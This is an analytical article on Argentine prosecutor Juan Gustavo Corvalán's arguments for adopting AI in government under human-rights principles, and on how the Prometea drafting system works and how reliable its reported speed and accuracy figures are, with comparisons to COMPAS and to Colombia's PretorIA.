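# Juan Gustavo Corvalán on AI, law and public administration in Argentina

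## Corvalán, his institutions and the legal setting

Juan Gustavo Corvalán is an Argentine prosecutor and professor of administrative law who works on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in courts and government. As a deputy attorney general of the City of Buenos Aires, he signs legal opinions in lawsuits between residents and the City government. He also directs the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, known as IALAB, at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) law faculty. From 2017, the City's prosecutors and the laboratory built Prometea, a system to match new cases with past ones and draft the documents. Corvalán argues that governments should adopt AI quickly because it can make rights effective, and that the law should rule out opaque systems wherever fundamental rights are at stake. His office has since moved to ChatGPT, which is in tension with his argument against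 opaque systems.

Corvalán comes from Cutral Co, a town in the Patagonian province of Neuquén. In a talk covered by the local outlet *Cutral Co al Instante*, he described taking a law degree at UBA, then a doctorate in law, then a master's in AI. He said he started developing predictive systems in 2016 and 2017, when people looked at him as if to ask what on earth he was doing. He also said that rejecting AI is the worst thing a society can do. The author's note to an article by Corvalán and Palumbo lists a UBA professorship in the elements of administrative law, postdoctoral work at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, and the directorship of the legal periodical *Diario DPI*.

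He publishes mostly in Spanish. He edited the *Tratado de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, a collective treatise on AI and law, and in 2019 wrote a study of AI and employment with L. Cevasco. Wierzba (2025), a professor of civil law at UBA, cites an article he wrote on generative AI such as ChatGPT. *Prometea* (Corvalán, 2020) is the main source for readers without Spanish. It is his English-language account of the Prometea system, whose development he led.

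A UBA-IALAB course, whose programme dates from about 2020, was open to lawyers, judges, officials and programmers. It covered topics from data protection and algorithmic discrimination to AI in health care, public purchasing and criminal law, and aimed to train a new kind of lawyer who would join the teams that design or audit AI systems. Students had to write up an innovation project in at most 20 pages, using the "Prometea experience" as their guide. The laboratory was therefore teaching, as a model case, a system it had helped to build. Corvalán's co-author Palumbo headed a department in the prosecutors' office that used Prometea. Most of the published figures on Prometea come from people or institutions with these ties to it.

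### The work from 2017 to 2026

Prometea dates from 2017. A pilot began in August 2019 in the civil courts of one district of Buenos Aires Province, on traffic accident cases. From 2020, investigators in the City of Buenos Aires used a version of Prometea against the trade in child sexual abuse material. Corvalán also helped create PretorIA, a related system for Colombia's Constitutional Court, which won a 2020 prize for best tool in the justice field.

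After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the laboratory focused much of its work on generative AI. IALAB wrote guidelines for using ChatGPT in the justice system in 2023 and published a study of generative AI at work in 2024. It then took part in a pilot across the country's courts. The results appear in *Resultados Programa Piloto IA generativa* (2025), published by JUFEJUS, the board that brings together the high courts of the provinces and the City. In 2026 the City prosecutors' office, the Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires (2026), issued a public tender for AI consultancy, with bids set for 29 June. The office's bid evaluators (2026) recommended Datacloud S.A., at about 179.7 million pesos.

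Corvalán's posts have changed little over most of this period. The 2020 article describes him as deputy attorney general and co-director of IALAB; later pages call him its director. The Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires lists him as a deputy attorney general in its annual reports for 2023 and 2024, *Memoria Institucional 2023* (2024) and *Memoria Institucional 2024* (2025), the latter in a version revised in September 2025.

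In 2026 the City's attorney general, Juan Bautista Mahiques, became national justice minister. El Cronista identified Javier Martín López Zavaleta, until then the deputy for criminal cases, as his replacement. Noticias del 6 reported that López Zavaleta would serve for as long as Mahiques is in the national government, or until the City names a new attorney general. Neither outlet mentioned a change in Corvalán's position, but the last firm date for his holding it is September 2025.

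### Courts, prosecutors and the legal opinion

Argentina is a federation with several court systems. Federal courts deal with federal matters across the country, and each of the 23 provinces has its own courts for ordinary disputes. The City of Buenos Aires, the national capital, gained autonomy in the constitutional reform of 1994 and adopted its own constitution in 1996. It has its own judges and high court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia.

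The handover remains incomplete, and national courts that predate the City's autonomy still hear most civil, commercial and labour suits that arise there. The City's prosecutors argued for years that the Tribunal Superior should be the last local court for those suits too, and the national Supreme Court agreed in *Levinas* in December 2024.

Prosecutors are divided along the same lines, and their offices have similar names. The national office, the Ministerio Público Fiscal (2026), has its own resolution on AI. Buenos Aires Province, which surrounds the capital but does not include it, has a separate office with an in-house chat platform called ChatIA and its own AI policy, set out in *Marco normativo y estratégico para la adopción responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio Público de la provincia de Buenos Aires, 2025). Corvalán works for a third office, the Public Prosecutor's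 Office of the City, whose decisions about AI bind nobody outside that office.

Corvalán's work as a prosecutor involves lawsuits against the state, not criminal charges. Argentine prosecutors take part in these lawsuits because they also have a duty to defend legality and the general interests of society. For example, if the City refuses a housing subsidy to a family about to lose its home, the family can sue, often by *amparo*, a fast-track action for the protection of constitutional rights. The City government's own lawyers defend the refusal, while the prosecutor represents neither side and advises the court on what the law requires. The prosecutor has the same role in public-employment cases, where a City employee claims unpaid salary or seeks reinstatement or compensation after a dismissal.

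That position is the legal opinion, in Spanish the *dictamen*. Canda (2026), an opinion by a federal prosecutor, is a fair example. The case was an *amparo* against the agency that manages state property, over documents that the claimant said were missing. Canda first sets out the claimant's request for an order to hand over the documents, then the agency's request that the court reject the claim or, failing that, declare it moot. Such opinions run to several pages (Canda's has ten), and much of the text summarizes the two sides.

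Judges decide cases by issuing rulings. In *Sancor Cooperativas Unidas Limitada contra GCBA sobre acción meramente declarativa* (2024), the judges of the City's administrative appeals court, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, considered only whether the judgment under appeal was lawful, and their answer settled the appeal. Judges read the prosecutor's opinion before they rule, but they may disagree with it. To promote legal certainty, Corvalán's office tracks how far the Tribunal Superior's rulings match the prosecutors' views.

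Writers on Prometea often confuse prosecutors' advice with court rulings. *Argentina*, a survey of AI in the country's justice system by Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, describes prosecutors using Prometea to produce "rulings". A prosecutor's draft is advice to a court, whether a person or software wrote it, and judges still decide the case. This gives people some protection from bad drafts, but a busy court may rely on the advice it gets.

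The Public Prosecutor's Office of the City received 1,507 cases from the Tribunal Superior in 2024, 22% more than in 2023 and 83% more than in 2020, though 2020 was probably a low starting point because it was the first year of the pandemic. The office also gives a compound growth rate of 45% a year, which must be a mistake, since 83% over four years is about 16% a year. About 65% of the 2024 cases were administrative, tax and consumer cases, which are Corvalán's field. He and his staff produced 820 opinions that year, roughly three every working day and nearly two thirds of those the office wrote for the Tribunal Superior.

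Of those 820 opinions, 336 were about public employment, and cases on housing and food subsidies were also rising. Such cases repeat because the same government is always the defendant, applying the same rules to people in similar positions, and each claimant has to sue separately. Argentine courts do not treat precedent as strictly binding, so a win for one family does not oblige the City to pay the next. The office credits digital case files with speeding up cases in both the City's administrative courts and the Tribunal Superior, but the intake has kept growing. A lawyer handling these cases writes nearly the same document repeatedly, changing the names, dates and amounts, and has to notice the one file in which the facts are different, because missing it would hurt someone. With so much repetition, it is easy to see why Corvalán looked for a machine to do the drafting.

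### Three kinds of AI, and the black box

Three techniques matter for what Corvalán built and what came after it. The oldest is the expert system, a set of rules that people write in advance. A lawyer might specify that if the claimant has young children and no fixed address, the draft must include the paragraph on the rights of minors. The program prompts the user for the facts, applies the rules and assembles the text. Because it only follows rules that people wrote, a person can find the faulty rule when it goes wrong, but it is weak on cases that nobody anticipated.

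In supervised learning, people label finished cases, for example as "subsidy granted" or "subsidy refused". The program finds features that tend to go with each label and uses them to classify new cases. In Prometea, as Corvalán describes it, those features are keywords, strings of characters that staff who know the files refine together with the system. Nobody has to write out the rules, but the program can only learn what past officials did, so if they treated some group of claimants badly, it learns that too.

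Generative language models are the third kind, and ChatGPT is the best known. The *Guía de recomendaciones para el uso ético, responsable y adecuado de IA*, from the City government's lawyers at the Procuración General de la Ciudad Autónoma de Buenos Aires, defines assistants of this type as systems that simulate human conversation by interpreting instructions in ordinary language and producing relevant, coherent answers. The model has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which fragment of a word comes next, and it builds an answer by repeating that prediction. It is far more flexible than a keyword system because it can summarise a file or draft an argument on a subject without a prepared template. It can also write a fluent citation to a judgment that does not exist. In August 2025 an appeals court in the province of Santa Fe admonished a lawyer for filing such citations.

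A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasoning from one to the other cannot be followed. A system is traceable if someone can reconstruct, step by step, how it reached its result. In the 2020 article, Corvalán requires traceability for any AI that affects health, freedom, security or other fundamental rights, and he states that Prometea uses only traceable algorithms.

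An expert system meets the standard of traceability Corvalán described in 2020 almost by definition. A supervised learning system may or may not meet it, depending on the model. A classifier that counts keywords is easy to follow, but one built on a large neural network is not, because its calculation is spread over millions of adjustable numbers. Generative models also have difficulty meeting the standard. An office can record every instruction and answer, and an engineer with access to the model can in principle repeat each multiplication, but neither produces a reason that a claimant could contest. Records of use are still worth having, though they provide less than the traceability Corvalán described.

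Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues point out in *Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial*, a study for the national government, that the opacity of an AI system can make it hard to check whether the system complies with existing laws.

### The law in the absence of an AI act

Argentina had no nationwide law on AI in court proceedings in August 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, which described a comprehensive framework as still in preparation. Two later articles suggest that this had not changed. El Litoral's *Corrientes* (2026) recounts that legislators in the province of Corrientes were hearing opposed views in June 2026 on whether AI needs regulating at all. At the end of October, Dergarabedian (2026) reported in *La IA llega a los tribunales argentinos sin reglas claras de auditoría* that AI was reaching the courts without clear rules for auditing it. Neither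 article rules out a recent national statute, but both are unlikely to have overlooked one.

Congress has received many proposals on AI. *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a dossier by its library, the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, has a section on bills. The national executive issued recommendations for reliable AI in June 2023, but they were voluntary and, as Costa and colleagues note, did not provide for monitoring systems or investigating accidents. They also counted nine areas of the executive with AI initiatives and found no coordination among them. In September 2023 the executive set up a board of ministries to draw up a common strategy. Several provincial courts have since adopted protocols for generative AI, which apply only to their own staff.

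In the meantime, general law applies. The Personal Data Protection Law, number 25.326, covers personal data in public and private hands but does not mention AI. A 2023 bill to update it would have given people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely or partly on automated processing. The inclusion of "partly" would have extended that right to much of the work of offices like Corvalán's. The federal code of criminal procedure requires that evidence be lawfully obtained, which helps a defendant facing AI-generated evidence. A family in a housing case would instead have to rely on the guarantees of equality, privacy and a fair hearing in the Constitution and in the human rights treaties to which Argentina is a party.

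Courts have already used those guarantees to stop one system. From 2019 the City ran live facial recognition in its streets and railway stations, comparing passers-by with a national database of fugitives. A judge suspended the system in April 2022 over allegations that officials had used it for unauthorised searches. That September, a City court ruled that the conditions under which it operated were unconstitutional. The City's appeals court agreed in 2023, keeping the system off until the government put the missing safeguards in place. With no AI statute to apply, the appeals judges relied on the constitutional rights to privacy, equality and the presumption of innocence.

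## Corvalán's case for adopting AI under human rights principles

Corvalán's position goes back to *La primera inteligencia artificial predictiva al servicio de la Justicia* (Corvalán, 2017), an article published in the law journal *La Ley* on 29 September 2017, when his office was still testing Prometea. He describes a bright side of AI, in which it helps people get what they are already legally entitled to, and a dark side, in which it can harm those same people in ways they cannot see or contest. He wants the state to pursue the benefits immediately, while writing legal principles to guard against the harms.

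### The cost of waiting

Corvalán argues for speed because the longer the government takes, the more the citizen loses. When an office moves from paper to digital files, it saves days of carrying documents around, and those days matter as much to someone in Neuquén, in the south, as to someone in Salta, in the north.

Corvalán thinks unequal development is a reason for governments to work on AI and older problems, such as lack of electricity, at the same time. He notes that in 2017, 1.3 billion people had no electricity and 4 billion had no internet connection. Within Argentina, the City of Buenos Aires had a fully digital administration while some provinces had not started on one. Online fraud, harassment and the grooming of children already reach people in every province, whether or not its government has gone digital, so a government that deals only with the older problems leaves a growing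 number of people unprotected. Corvalán also thinks the law reacted too late to the internet and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

This argument is convincing for online crime, which does harm whether or not the government acts. It is weaker for AI inside a government office, where some of the harms begin only when the office adopts the system. A province without digital files also has little data for a system to learn from, and spending on AI leaves it less money for water. Corvalán does not weigh that cost in the article.

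His better argument is that AI could help people who have trouble dealing with the state. He borrows the idea of "intelligence at the interface" from Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Apple's voice assistant Siri. The user talks or types, and the software finds the right service and deals with the other systems involved. A blind person, or someone who reads with difficulty, could ask for a housing subsidy aloud instead of working through forms. Corvalán concludes that technology of this kind, when it serves rights, becomes a right itself.

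The legal support he offers is weak. He cites law 27.078, which declares the development of information and communication technology to be in the public interest and refers to guaranteeing access to telecommunications. This would give a claimant a connection, but it does not oblige any office to provide an assistant. He could argue more easily from the rights people already have. If a blind claimant can apply for a subsidy without another person's help only by using a voice assistant, the duty to make the subsidy accessible might well require one.

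### Redesigning offices and keeping the staff

Corvalán turned this into a programme for public bodies when he presented Prometea to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States. In his summary of that presentation, he firmly rejects using more technology to do the same things. He argues that many offices that gave up paper only replaced one bureaucracy with another, in which staff click through windows and copy data between programs. In his view, an office should first redesign the procedure and sort and standardise its data, because AI depends on it. It can then automate the routine work.

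In *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, from about 2019, Corvalán and Palumbo report that staff in Corvalán's own office no longer had to check case details against delivery slips, sign each slip on paper or file the copies. But to publish a legal opinion on the official website, someone still had to email the department that controlled the site, and only a change in the organisation could remove that step.

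Corvalán promises that automation will not eliminate jobs, reasoning that a job consists of many tasks and machines take over only some of them. He and Palumbo listed 169 tasks in the deputy attorney general's office and judged that software could do 54 of them completely and 41 in part. In their view, people had to keep doing the other 74, which mostly required critical thinking or solving problems under great uncertainty. Six staff members gave up routine tasks for work that the office had been putting off, such as research, digests of case law and unusually complex files. Corvalán wants senior officials to organise retraining for workers whose age or lack of training puts them at a disadvantage.

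Six people in one office are not much evidence, and this office had a rising caseload to absorb whatever time they saved. Corvalán and Palumbo also point to Japan, a leader in robotics, where unemployment fell from 5.1% in 2010 to 2.4% in 2018. But Japan's working-age population was shrinking over those years, which would keep unemployment low with or without robots. Managers decide whether an office keeps its staff, and with the same technology they can either use the saved time to handle more cases or leave posts empty as people retire.

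The count of tasks is also dated. The two authors wrote that machines could not take over the complex tasks "for now", and that the office would have to keep updating its classification. Language models can now attempt many of the tasks they assigned to humans. Corvalán has also become more careful about AI's effect on jobs, expressing a hope where he once made a forecast. In 2019 he and Palumbo wrote that technological unemployment was getting further and further away. In the Neuquén talk that Cutral Co al Instante covered, probably in early 2025, he said that he did not want AI to put people out of work and that the idea was for it to improve them.

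### When the state may not use AI

The limits begin with a distinction from environmental law. Prevention deals with risks that someone has verified, and precaution with risks that are only possible. Corvalán applies precaution to AI that affects fundamental rights such as health, liberty, equality and security. Nobody may use such a system in these circumstances:

1. Its source code is closed, or it is a black box.
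2. Its algorithm lacks traceability.
3. Nobody can guarantee an off-switch or some other secure way to contain it.
4. At any stage of design, development or use, it turns out to rely on distinctions that violate equality and non-discrimination.

Corvalán would apply these conditions to systems such as those that predict disease or advise on parole, but not to a program that recommends songs.

The wording leaves unclear whether one of the four circumstances is enough, but it probably is, since Corvalán rejects risk scores in criminal courts for their opacity alone. That would make the rule strict, because in 2017 he described the most sophisticated systems of the day, including Siri and IBM's Watson, as true black boxes. He added that there is often no technical way to reconstruct a neural network's steps, even if the developer discloses the code. ChatGPT has this problem too.

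In one part of the article, Corvalán asks for an understandable explanation of the criteria behind a result. In another, he asks that the system be able to account, step by step, for its technical operations from beginning to end. A program could meet either standard without the other, since a claimant would learn nothing from a complete log, and a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the program reached its answer. He seems to want both, and which standard applies greatly affects what an office may buy.

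Corvalán adds three principles to these conditions. The least developed is self-determination, which he bases on human dignity. He argues that because people increasingly get the information they use to make decisions through AI, states must protect their ability to choose and to know. In practice, this mostly means applying familiar data-protection rules, such as using personal data only where necessary and for a definite purpose.

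Corvalán's principle of maximum access requires a public body that designs or uses AI, itself or through a contractor, to give the greatest possible access to how the system processes information. He extends this duty to private organisations that receive public money or serve public ends, as far as their AI relates to that money or those ends.

The non-discrimination principle bars systems from processing data with biases or distinctions based on race, sex, religion, political opinion or the other grounds in the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. One of those grounds is economic position, so the principle, taken literally, would stop a program from sorting applications for housing subsidies, which exist to treat poor people differently. The fourth condition is better drafted because it excludes only distinctions that violate equality.

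### The impartial validator

To check that AI follows these principles, Corvalán proposes three stages taken from an AI textbook: verification, validation and evaluation. In verification, experts check how the system is built for consistency, completeness, correctness and redundancy. Where possible, they also work through the process themselves to see whether they get the same results. This suits systems built on written rules, but with a large neural network, experts can only test how it behaves. Corvalán says less about the other two stages. In engineering, validation usually means checking that a system does the job its users need, and evaluation means judging how useful it is in practice.

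Corvalán's most original contribution is a rule that those who design, train or develop a system may not take part in validating it. He calls this the principle of the validator's impartiality. He also wants the law to require public authorities to take part in validation. The rule covers only systems that affect matters such as life, security, liberty and health. The reasoning, familiar from auditing, is that developers want their system to succeed and tend to test it on the cases they had in mind when they built it.

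The same article contains an awkward counterexample. Corvalán writes that "we", the office that developed Prometea, will spend the rest of September and all of October validating its predictions. He could answer that Prometea only produces drafts, which staff check before a prosecutor signs them. But some of those drafts concern families about to lose their homes, and it is hard to see why a system used in such cases should be exempt from the rule.

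### COMPAS and the judge who gives no reasons

Corvalán's main example of a system he wants to keep out of the courts is COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It compares each person with a reference population and weighs factors such as education and age at first offence. By his account, a 25-year-old who first offended at 16 would score 8 or more. Northpointe, the company behind it, did not publish the calculation.

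Corvalán objects to COMPAS with an analogy. Two people go to court over whether one owes the other 20,000 pesos. The judge considers various factors and rules that nothing is owed, but does not say how he weighed them. Argentine lawyers would call that ruling arbitrary, and a higher court could strike it down. A risk score has the same defect, so Corvalán concludes that the Constitution and the human rights treaties rule out using one in parole decisions.

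With COMPAS, by contrast, a judge reads the score, then makes the ruling and writes the reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took roughly this view in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016. Eric Loomis had challenged the use of COMPAS at his sentencing, partly because the program took gender into account. The court rejected the challenge because the sentencing judge had independent grounds for the sentence, but it required warnings about the program's limits in future cases. Corvalán cites Loomis's complaint about gender but does not discuss the outcome, which goes against his argument.

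He could give a good answer, though. If the score changed the sentence, the judge's reasons leave out part of the basis for it, and if the score changed nothing, the court did not need it. Judges do rely on other things they cannot fully explain, such as a psychiatrist's impression of a defendant, but the defence can question the psychiatrist and call another one. A defendant can correct a wrong date of birth in COMPAS but cannot dispute the weight the program gave to it.

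Corvalán concedes in a footnote that juries are a harder case. They convict people without giving reasons, which he treats as a feature of English-speaking legal systems. But several Argentine provinces, including Neuquén, also use juries, so Argentine law allows some unexplained decisions about liberty. The exception is narrow. Jurors decide on guilt after hearing the evidence in open court, and then a judge, who must give reasons, sets the sentence. Risk scores are used at sentencing and parole, where the duty to give reasons still applies.

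The analogy holds, then, but it supports only Corvalán's demand for an understandable explanation, not his demand for step-by-step traceability. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through the judge's brain, but the law requires judges to give reasons that a losing party can challenge. Some risk scores would meet that standard, such as a published table that adds two points for a previous conviction and one for missing a court date, even if it predicted badly. Corvalán's conclusion that AI cannot currently be used in this field at all is therefore too broad.

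His evidence that COMPAS discriminates comes from the American news organisation ProPublica, which compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with what they did over the next two years. Of those COMPAS had marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% did so, and of those it had marked as likely to commit a crime of any kind, 61% did. COMPAS more often wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. After ProPublica controlled for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, Black defendants were still 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for violent crime and 45% more likely to get one for crime in general.

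Corvalán calls the 20% figure notably unreliable, but it means little without the base rate, the share of all defendants who commit a violent crime within two years. If that share is 5%, then 20% is a useful warning. He also mentions Northpointe's reply only in a footnote, though it deserves more attention. The company argued that a high score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants, which can be true even if its critics are also right.

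In a hypothetical example, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10%. A flag is equally accurate in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, which is ProPublica's complaint. When base rates differ, any imperfect score that is equally accurate and equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups will have this problem. Someone has to decide which kind of equality counts, and Corvalán does not say which in his fourth condition.

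### Trade secrets

Trade secret law allowed Northpointe to withhold its calculation. Corvalán accepts that protection for online shops and advertising, but thinks it must give way where human dignity is at stake. He cites article 13.2(a) of the American Convention on Human Rights, under which the law may hold people liable for what they publish if that is necessary to protect the rights or reputation of others. This is a strange choice, since the article is about speech and creates no obvious duty to disclose a formula. The right to a defence would support his argument better, because accused people cannot answer evidence they are not allowed to examine.

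On that ground he is right about the courts, since a defendant cannot decline a trial the way a company can decline a state contract whose terms it dislikes. But full publication may not be necessary. A judge could let a defence expert inspect the code under a duty of confidentiality, which would give the defendant most of what matters and keep the code secret from the company's competitors. Corvalán's first condition does not allow this compromise because it excludes closed code altogether.

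### Loss of human control

Corvalán also mentions existential risk, by which he means the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. He cites the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in early 2017 with more than 2,500 signatories by his count, including Stephen Hawking. The principles call for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected harm, especially for catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict safety and control measures. Corvalán then sets the subject aside, writing that it is extremely complex and belongs to the medium and long term, whereas AI was already affecting people's fundamental rights.

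That was a sensible choice in 2017 for an article about courts and government offices, and he kept some of the worry in his third condition, which concerns an off-switch or secure containment. The condition is trivial for a program that drafts legal opinions, since staff can stop using the program. It would matter much more for military weapons, which he lists among the areas where opaque systems are hard to accept. But he proposes no test of whether containment is secure, so the condition offers little guidance on the systems that would need it most.

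### From legal principles to Argentina's AI bills

In 2017 Corvalán called for international cooperation, rules that would include his principles, and legislation to prevent harm before it occurs. He left open how much human intervention is needed to make an AI system's result legitimate. His programme for the Organization of American States partly answered this by requiring adequate human supervision of the process and the decisions.

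His laboratory's later work focuses more on comparing rules and advising users. *Propuestas de regulación y recomendaciones de inteligencia artificial en el mundo* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues, 2024) surveys proposals from around the world, starting with the successive European drafts of what became the EU's AI Act. *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues, 2024) advises courts on using ChatGPT and other text-generating AI responsibly and diligently. Recommendations on careful use tend to assume that a court may use an opaque system, whereas the 2017 article had asked whether it may do so at all.

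Corvalán went further in the same direction in the Neuquén talk, at an event on AI, energy and water that the provincial government organised with his laboratory. Cutral Co al Instante quoted him as saying that AI "is changing and will change" human beings as we know them, and that denying or rejecting it would therefore be a mistake. He had considered the same prospect at the end of the 2017 article, but there he suggested that people might one day need a right to remain diverse, random and imperfect. The difference in advice is probably due partly to the audience, since a speech to officials and energy companies is not the place for a list of legal conditions.

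Guilera, Pomares and colleagues (2025), in *Marcos regulatorios de la IA*, analysed 43 AI bills that were before Congress. A later bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), covers AI that the national state designs, buys or uses. Its aims, which include transparency in automated decisions and human supervision, are close to the principles Corvalán set out in 2017. It is unclear whether he supports this bill or any of the others. The 2026 bill would probably not bind his own office, since it is about the national state.

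President Javier Milei promised in 2026 to let AI develop free of premature regulation and announced plans for companies run by AI agents and robots, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*. Corvalán is also enthusiastic about adopting AI early, but the 2017 principles would require the state to regulate before harm occurs and to keep some systems out of use until outsiders have checked them.

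## How Prometea works and what its results show

With Prometea, Corvalán tried to show that a government office could adopt AI quickly and still explain how the software reached its results. Prometea combines an expert system with supervised learning, and staff use it by chat or voice. It fills in the office's own templates, unlike ChatGPT.

### From file number to draft

Suppose a family's claim for a housing subsidy has reached the Tribunal Superior, and the court needs the prosecutor's opinion. As Corvalán described the process in 2017, a staff member enters the file number before anyone has read the file. Prometea finds the case title on the Tribunal Superior's website, along with a second number for the main proceedings, which it uses to retrieve the first-instance and appeal rulings from the website of the City's courts. It then compares the keywords in those rulings with past cases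 and with the office's earlier opinions. If it finds a match, it looks up what the prosecutors advised in that case and proposes the template that gives the same advice.

The staff member fills in the missing details through the chat, and the program completes the draft. It handles formalities with written rules, for example by warning that a template does not apply because a deadline has passed. Staff check the draft before it goes for signature. Corvalán says the search and the prediction take less than 20 seconds.

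The match largely determines the advice. If the keywords miss an unusual feature of the family's situation, the draft will still look complete, and only someone who reads the file will notice the problem. Gajardo González, Quimbayo Ocampo and Domínguez Huencho (2025), in *¿Puede una IA ser su Señoría Ilustrísima?*, write that the prosecutor only has to review and correct the opinion. But this review is the family's main protection against a bad match. People also make sorting mistakes. Early on, a member of Corvalán's team filed a case under the wrong topic, and Prometea proposed the template for the correct one.

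### Training and keyword refinement

Corvalán's team started with more than 2,400 rulings and 1,400 of the office's legal opinions, which they grouped by topic and subtopic. The Blavatnik School of Government says Prometea was trained on 300,000 scanned documents. In Corvalán's 2020 article, 300,000 is the number of documents the program searches to find the earlier rulings in a case, so the smaller figures are probably the right ones for training.

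To refine the keywords, the program proposes strings that recur in one group of documents, and a lawyer who knows the subject accepts, improves or discards each one. Corvalán compares this exchange to ping-pong. For example, the phrase "no fixed address" might appear in almost every housing case, whether the family won or lost, so the lawyer would discard it. The lawyer would keep a phrase about a missing document if it appeared mostly in cases that families lost.

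### Prediction without black boxes

Corvalán calls this "prediction without black boxes" because a person can follow the path from the keywords to the result. In the version for traffic accidents, the program shows the main patterns behind its answer, for example that the victim was at fault. A lawyer can look for the passage in the ruling and check whether it means that.

This is an advantage over a large neural network, although a list of shared phrases explains only why the program chose a template, not why the family should lose. The legal reasons are in the template, and the prosecutor adopts them by signing. That seems good enough for a drafting tool, provided the prosecutor reads the file.

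Corvalán's claim that Prometea is always traceable may not hold for every version. The OECD's *AI use cases in LAC governments*, a study of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, describes a first version for Colombia's Constitutional Court as an adaptation of Prometea, and says that its successor used topic modelling "instead of neural networks". This suggests that the first version used neural networks. If it did, Corvalán's claim was wrong for that version. Corvalán describes topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, as Prometea's own method, so the Colombian version may have differed from the one in Buenos Aires.

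Corvalán's conditions rule out closed source code, but he does not say in his article who may inspect Prometea's code. The Blavatnik School of Government credits a private company, ZTZ Tech Group, with creating the tool, and Corvalán writes that the software and data are stored on a server outside the organisation that uses them.

### How 658 cases fit with 490 a month

Corvalán's best-known claim is that the office can prepare 1,000 opinions in housing cases in 45 days instead of 174. The OECD specifies that these are working days. The figures measure the time needed to draft the whole batch of opinions, and drafting is only part of a family's wait for a ruling.

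The OECD's chapter appears in *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), a report the OECD prepared with CAF, a Latin American development bank. According to the chapter, between October 2017 and mid-2020 the office used Prometea in 658 cases on housing, employment and the rights of people with disabilities, or about 20 a month.

*Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino* (Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño, 2026), a working paper for the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, repeats the figure of 658 cases and adds that output rose from about 130 to 490 cases a month. The Blavatnik School of Government reports the same increase, which it puts at nearly 300%. But at 490 a month, the office would have finished all 658 cases in about six weeks. The working paper cites the OECD report and a news article together as its sources, and the OECD's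 entry on Prometea does not include the monthly figures.

The figure of 490 is probably a drafting speed. At about 22 working days a month, an office that drafts 1,000 opinions in 45 working days drafts about 489 a month, and one that needs 174 days drafts about 126. The rise from 130 to 490 therefore looks like the housing claim converted into months. It describes what staff could produce if they worked only on housing cases and never ran out of them. But even in 2024, after four years of growth, the whole prosecutors' office received fewer than 130 cases a month from the Tribunal Superior.

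Prometea may still save time on each document. If the housing figures are right, it saves 129 working days per 1,000 opinions, or about 85 working days for 658 similar cases over just under three years. That would help a busy office, but it is far less than a fourfold increase in output.

### What 90% accuracy means

Böhmer and colleagues also report an accuracy rate of 90%. According to the OECD, this figure comes from 149 housing opinions, in which the prosecutors' decisions agreed with the system's proposals 90% of the time. That leaves about 15 disagreements, which are reassuring in one way because they show that prosecutors did not approve everything the program produced.

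However, agreement is a weak test of accuracy when the person deciding has already seen the proposal. A tired prosecutor might accept a poor draft that they would not have written themselves. Also, if the office gave the same advice in 85% of housing cases anyway, 90% agreement would be only a small improvement on always proposing that advice.

Corvalán gives a higher figure of 96% for cases on housing, education and work. Apolitical, a network for public servants, says this figure comes from the office's own proof-of-concept tests, which checked whether the program's proposed outcome matched the one a human expert would have given. Prometea may have done somewhat worse in daily use (90%) than in testing (96%), though the two figures cover different mixes of cases.

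### Colombia and the Inter-American Court

Colombia's counterpart to the *amparo* is the *tutela*. Judges send their *tutela* decisions to the Constitutional Court, which chooses a few for review. The court received more than 620,000 files in 2019, according to *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021), a study for the Colombian research centre Dejusticia.

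Corvalán writes that Prometea cut the time needed to select urgent cases there from 96 days to two minutes. This result came from a proof of concept that ran from November 2018 to January 2019, according to Saavedra and Upegui. It covered only health cases, and the project was on hold later in 2019, according to GISWatch's report on the trial, *Enthusiasm and complexity* (2019). GISWatch also questioned the widely repeated claim that the court had improved its handling of health cases by 900%, because the number apparently measured how fast the program created documents and left out the selection of cases. Corvalán's figures support that suspicion. He reports that Prometea produced 14 documents in 16 minutes, a task that used to take a person 2 hours and 40 minutes. That is ten times as fast, or an increase of 900%, although he gives it as 937%.

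The public learned little about how the trial worked. According to GISWatch, the speakers at a university event in March 2019 avoided every technical question about the data, the type of algorithm and possible bias. After civil society groups objected to the system's opacity, the court moved to PretorIA, which the OECD calls fully explainable and traceable. PretorIA labels rulings with categories that the court's staff defined, then produces summaries and statistics to help people choose cases. Saavedra and Upegui stress that it is a different system from Prometea. PretorIA was not yet in regular use in late 2020, the year it won its prize.

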